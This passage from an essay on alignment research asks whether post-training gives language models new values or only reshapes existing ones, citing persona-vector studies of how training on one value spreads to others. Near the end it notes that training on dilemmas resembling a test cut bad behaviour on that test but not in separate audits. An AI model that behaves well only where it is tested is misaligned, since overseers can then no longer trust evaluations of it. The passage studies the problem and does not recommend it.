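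Leakage seems the simplest explanation of the coin result. A useful test would be to give the base model Askell and colleagues' fourteen dialogues, followed by the same message. If the coin stayed fair, the preference would have to come from training. If it tilted towards the dice, a few examples would be enough to produce the preference as well as the character.

### Whether post-training teaches anything new

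The conditioning view would be easier to accept if post-training only drew out what a model had already learned, but Marks and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on whether it does. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in pretraining text. Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire the ability from scratch. Researchers have also found internal features that exist only after post-training. These often relate to refusals or to questions about the model's emotions, and Minder and colleagues (2025) found that they made up less than 1% of the features in their study.

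Ciphers and chess are skills, so they reveal little about values. The new features are more relevant, but a feature for refusals could be a new trigger for caution that the model already had.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, offer more direct evidence. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and respecting a user's choices. They trained four base models on 49 of these values, one value at a time, and measured how each kind of training changed the models' behaviour on all 66. If a is how strongly a model followed a value before training and a′ is how strongly it did so afterwards, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the spread is

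G = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if a′ is at least a, or (a′ − a)/a if it is lower

For example, if training on honest feedback raised respect for users' choices from 0.6 to 0.8, G would be 0.5, because the training closed half of the remaining gap.

The researchers then tried to predict the spread before training. For each value, they computed a persona vector from replies the base model wrote for and against it. Training on one value tended to increase another more when their vectors were more similar. The best activation-based methods reached a rank correlation of 0.45, compared with a maximum of 0.89 for any symmetric measure of similarity. Comparing written descriptions of the values gave only 0.05.

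The model's activations therefore contain information about how its values relate to each other that is missing from the values' definitions. The researchers recorded these activations before training the model on any value, which supports the view that training builds on relations the model already has. The similarities between values were also much alike in all the models tested, with an average correlation of 0.84.

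A correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained, though, and some of that could be new learning. Like other uses of persona vectors, the method can't cover values the model can't express. The researchers describe the activations as coming from values applied "in context", but they didn't use prompts full of examples. The study shows that in-context behaviour can help predict the effects of training, but it doesn't show that a prompt changes the model as training does.

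### Does it matter if the change is shallow?

A value that disappears with the prompt may still be a real value while it lasts, just as a man who loses his kindness after a head injury was still kind before it. Beckmann and Butlin argue that if language models have minds, a good candidate for the individual is the model as it runs in a single conversation, or a persona within that conversation. Attention gives such an individual some continuity by carrying information forward from earlier words. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token can draw on 64,000 links to earlier positions (100 positions × 80 layers × 8 heads per layer), far more than the written transcript preserves.

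This is a good answer to the objection that prompted values are too brief, but it doesn't show that they are stable. The models speaking as historical figures gave up most of their claims after one mild challenge, and a single system message had stopped Gemini from following reckless examples. A value should survive that kind of pressure. But the challenges to the historical figures concerned facts about the world, and a model, like a person, might respond differently if asked to reconsider its cruelty rather than its belief in the aether.

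For safety, it may matter only that a model behaves well consistently. If it always refuses to help poison a water supply, the refusal protects the people who drink the water whether or not it is sincere. But it is hard to establish that a model always refuses, because tests cover only a small sample of situations. Anthropic found that training a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in a test greatly reduced its bad behaviour on that test, but not in separate audits. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AIs behaving admirably improved behaviour more widely.

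Evidence about a model's internals is therefore useful mainly for predicting where a good performance will fail. Liu and colleagues, for example, trained a model on 64 different sets of six values. When the values in a set had more similar vectors, the model tended to keep to them better after the researchers inserted a contrary reply into the conversation (a correlation of 0.43). A truth probe might similarly help predict where a prompted character will fail, but its direction can reverse within a few turns, so developers would have to check it in the conversation where they meant to use it.
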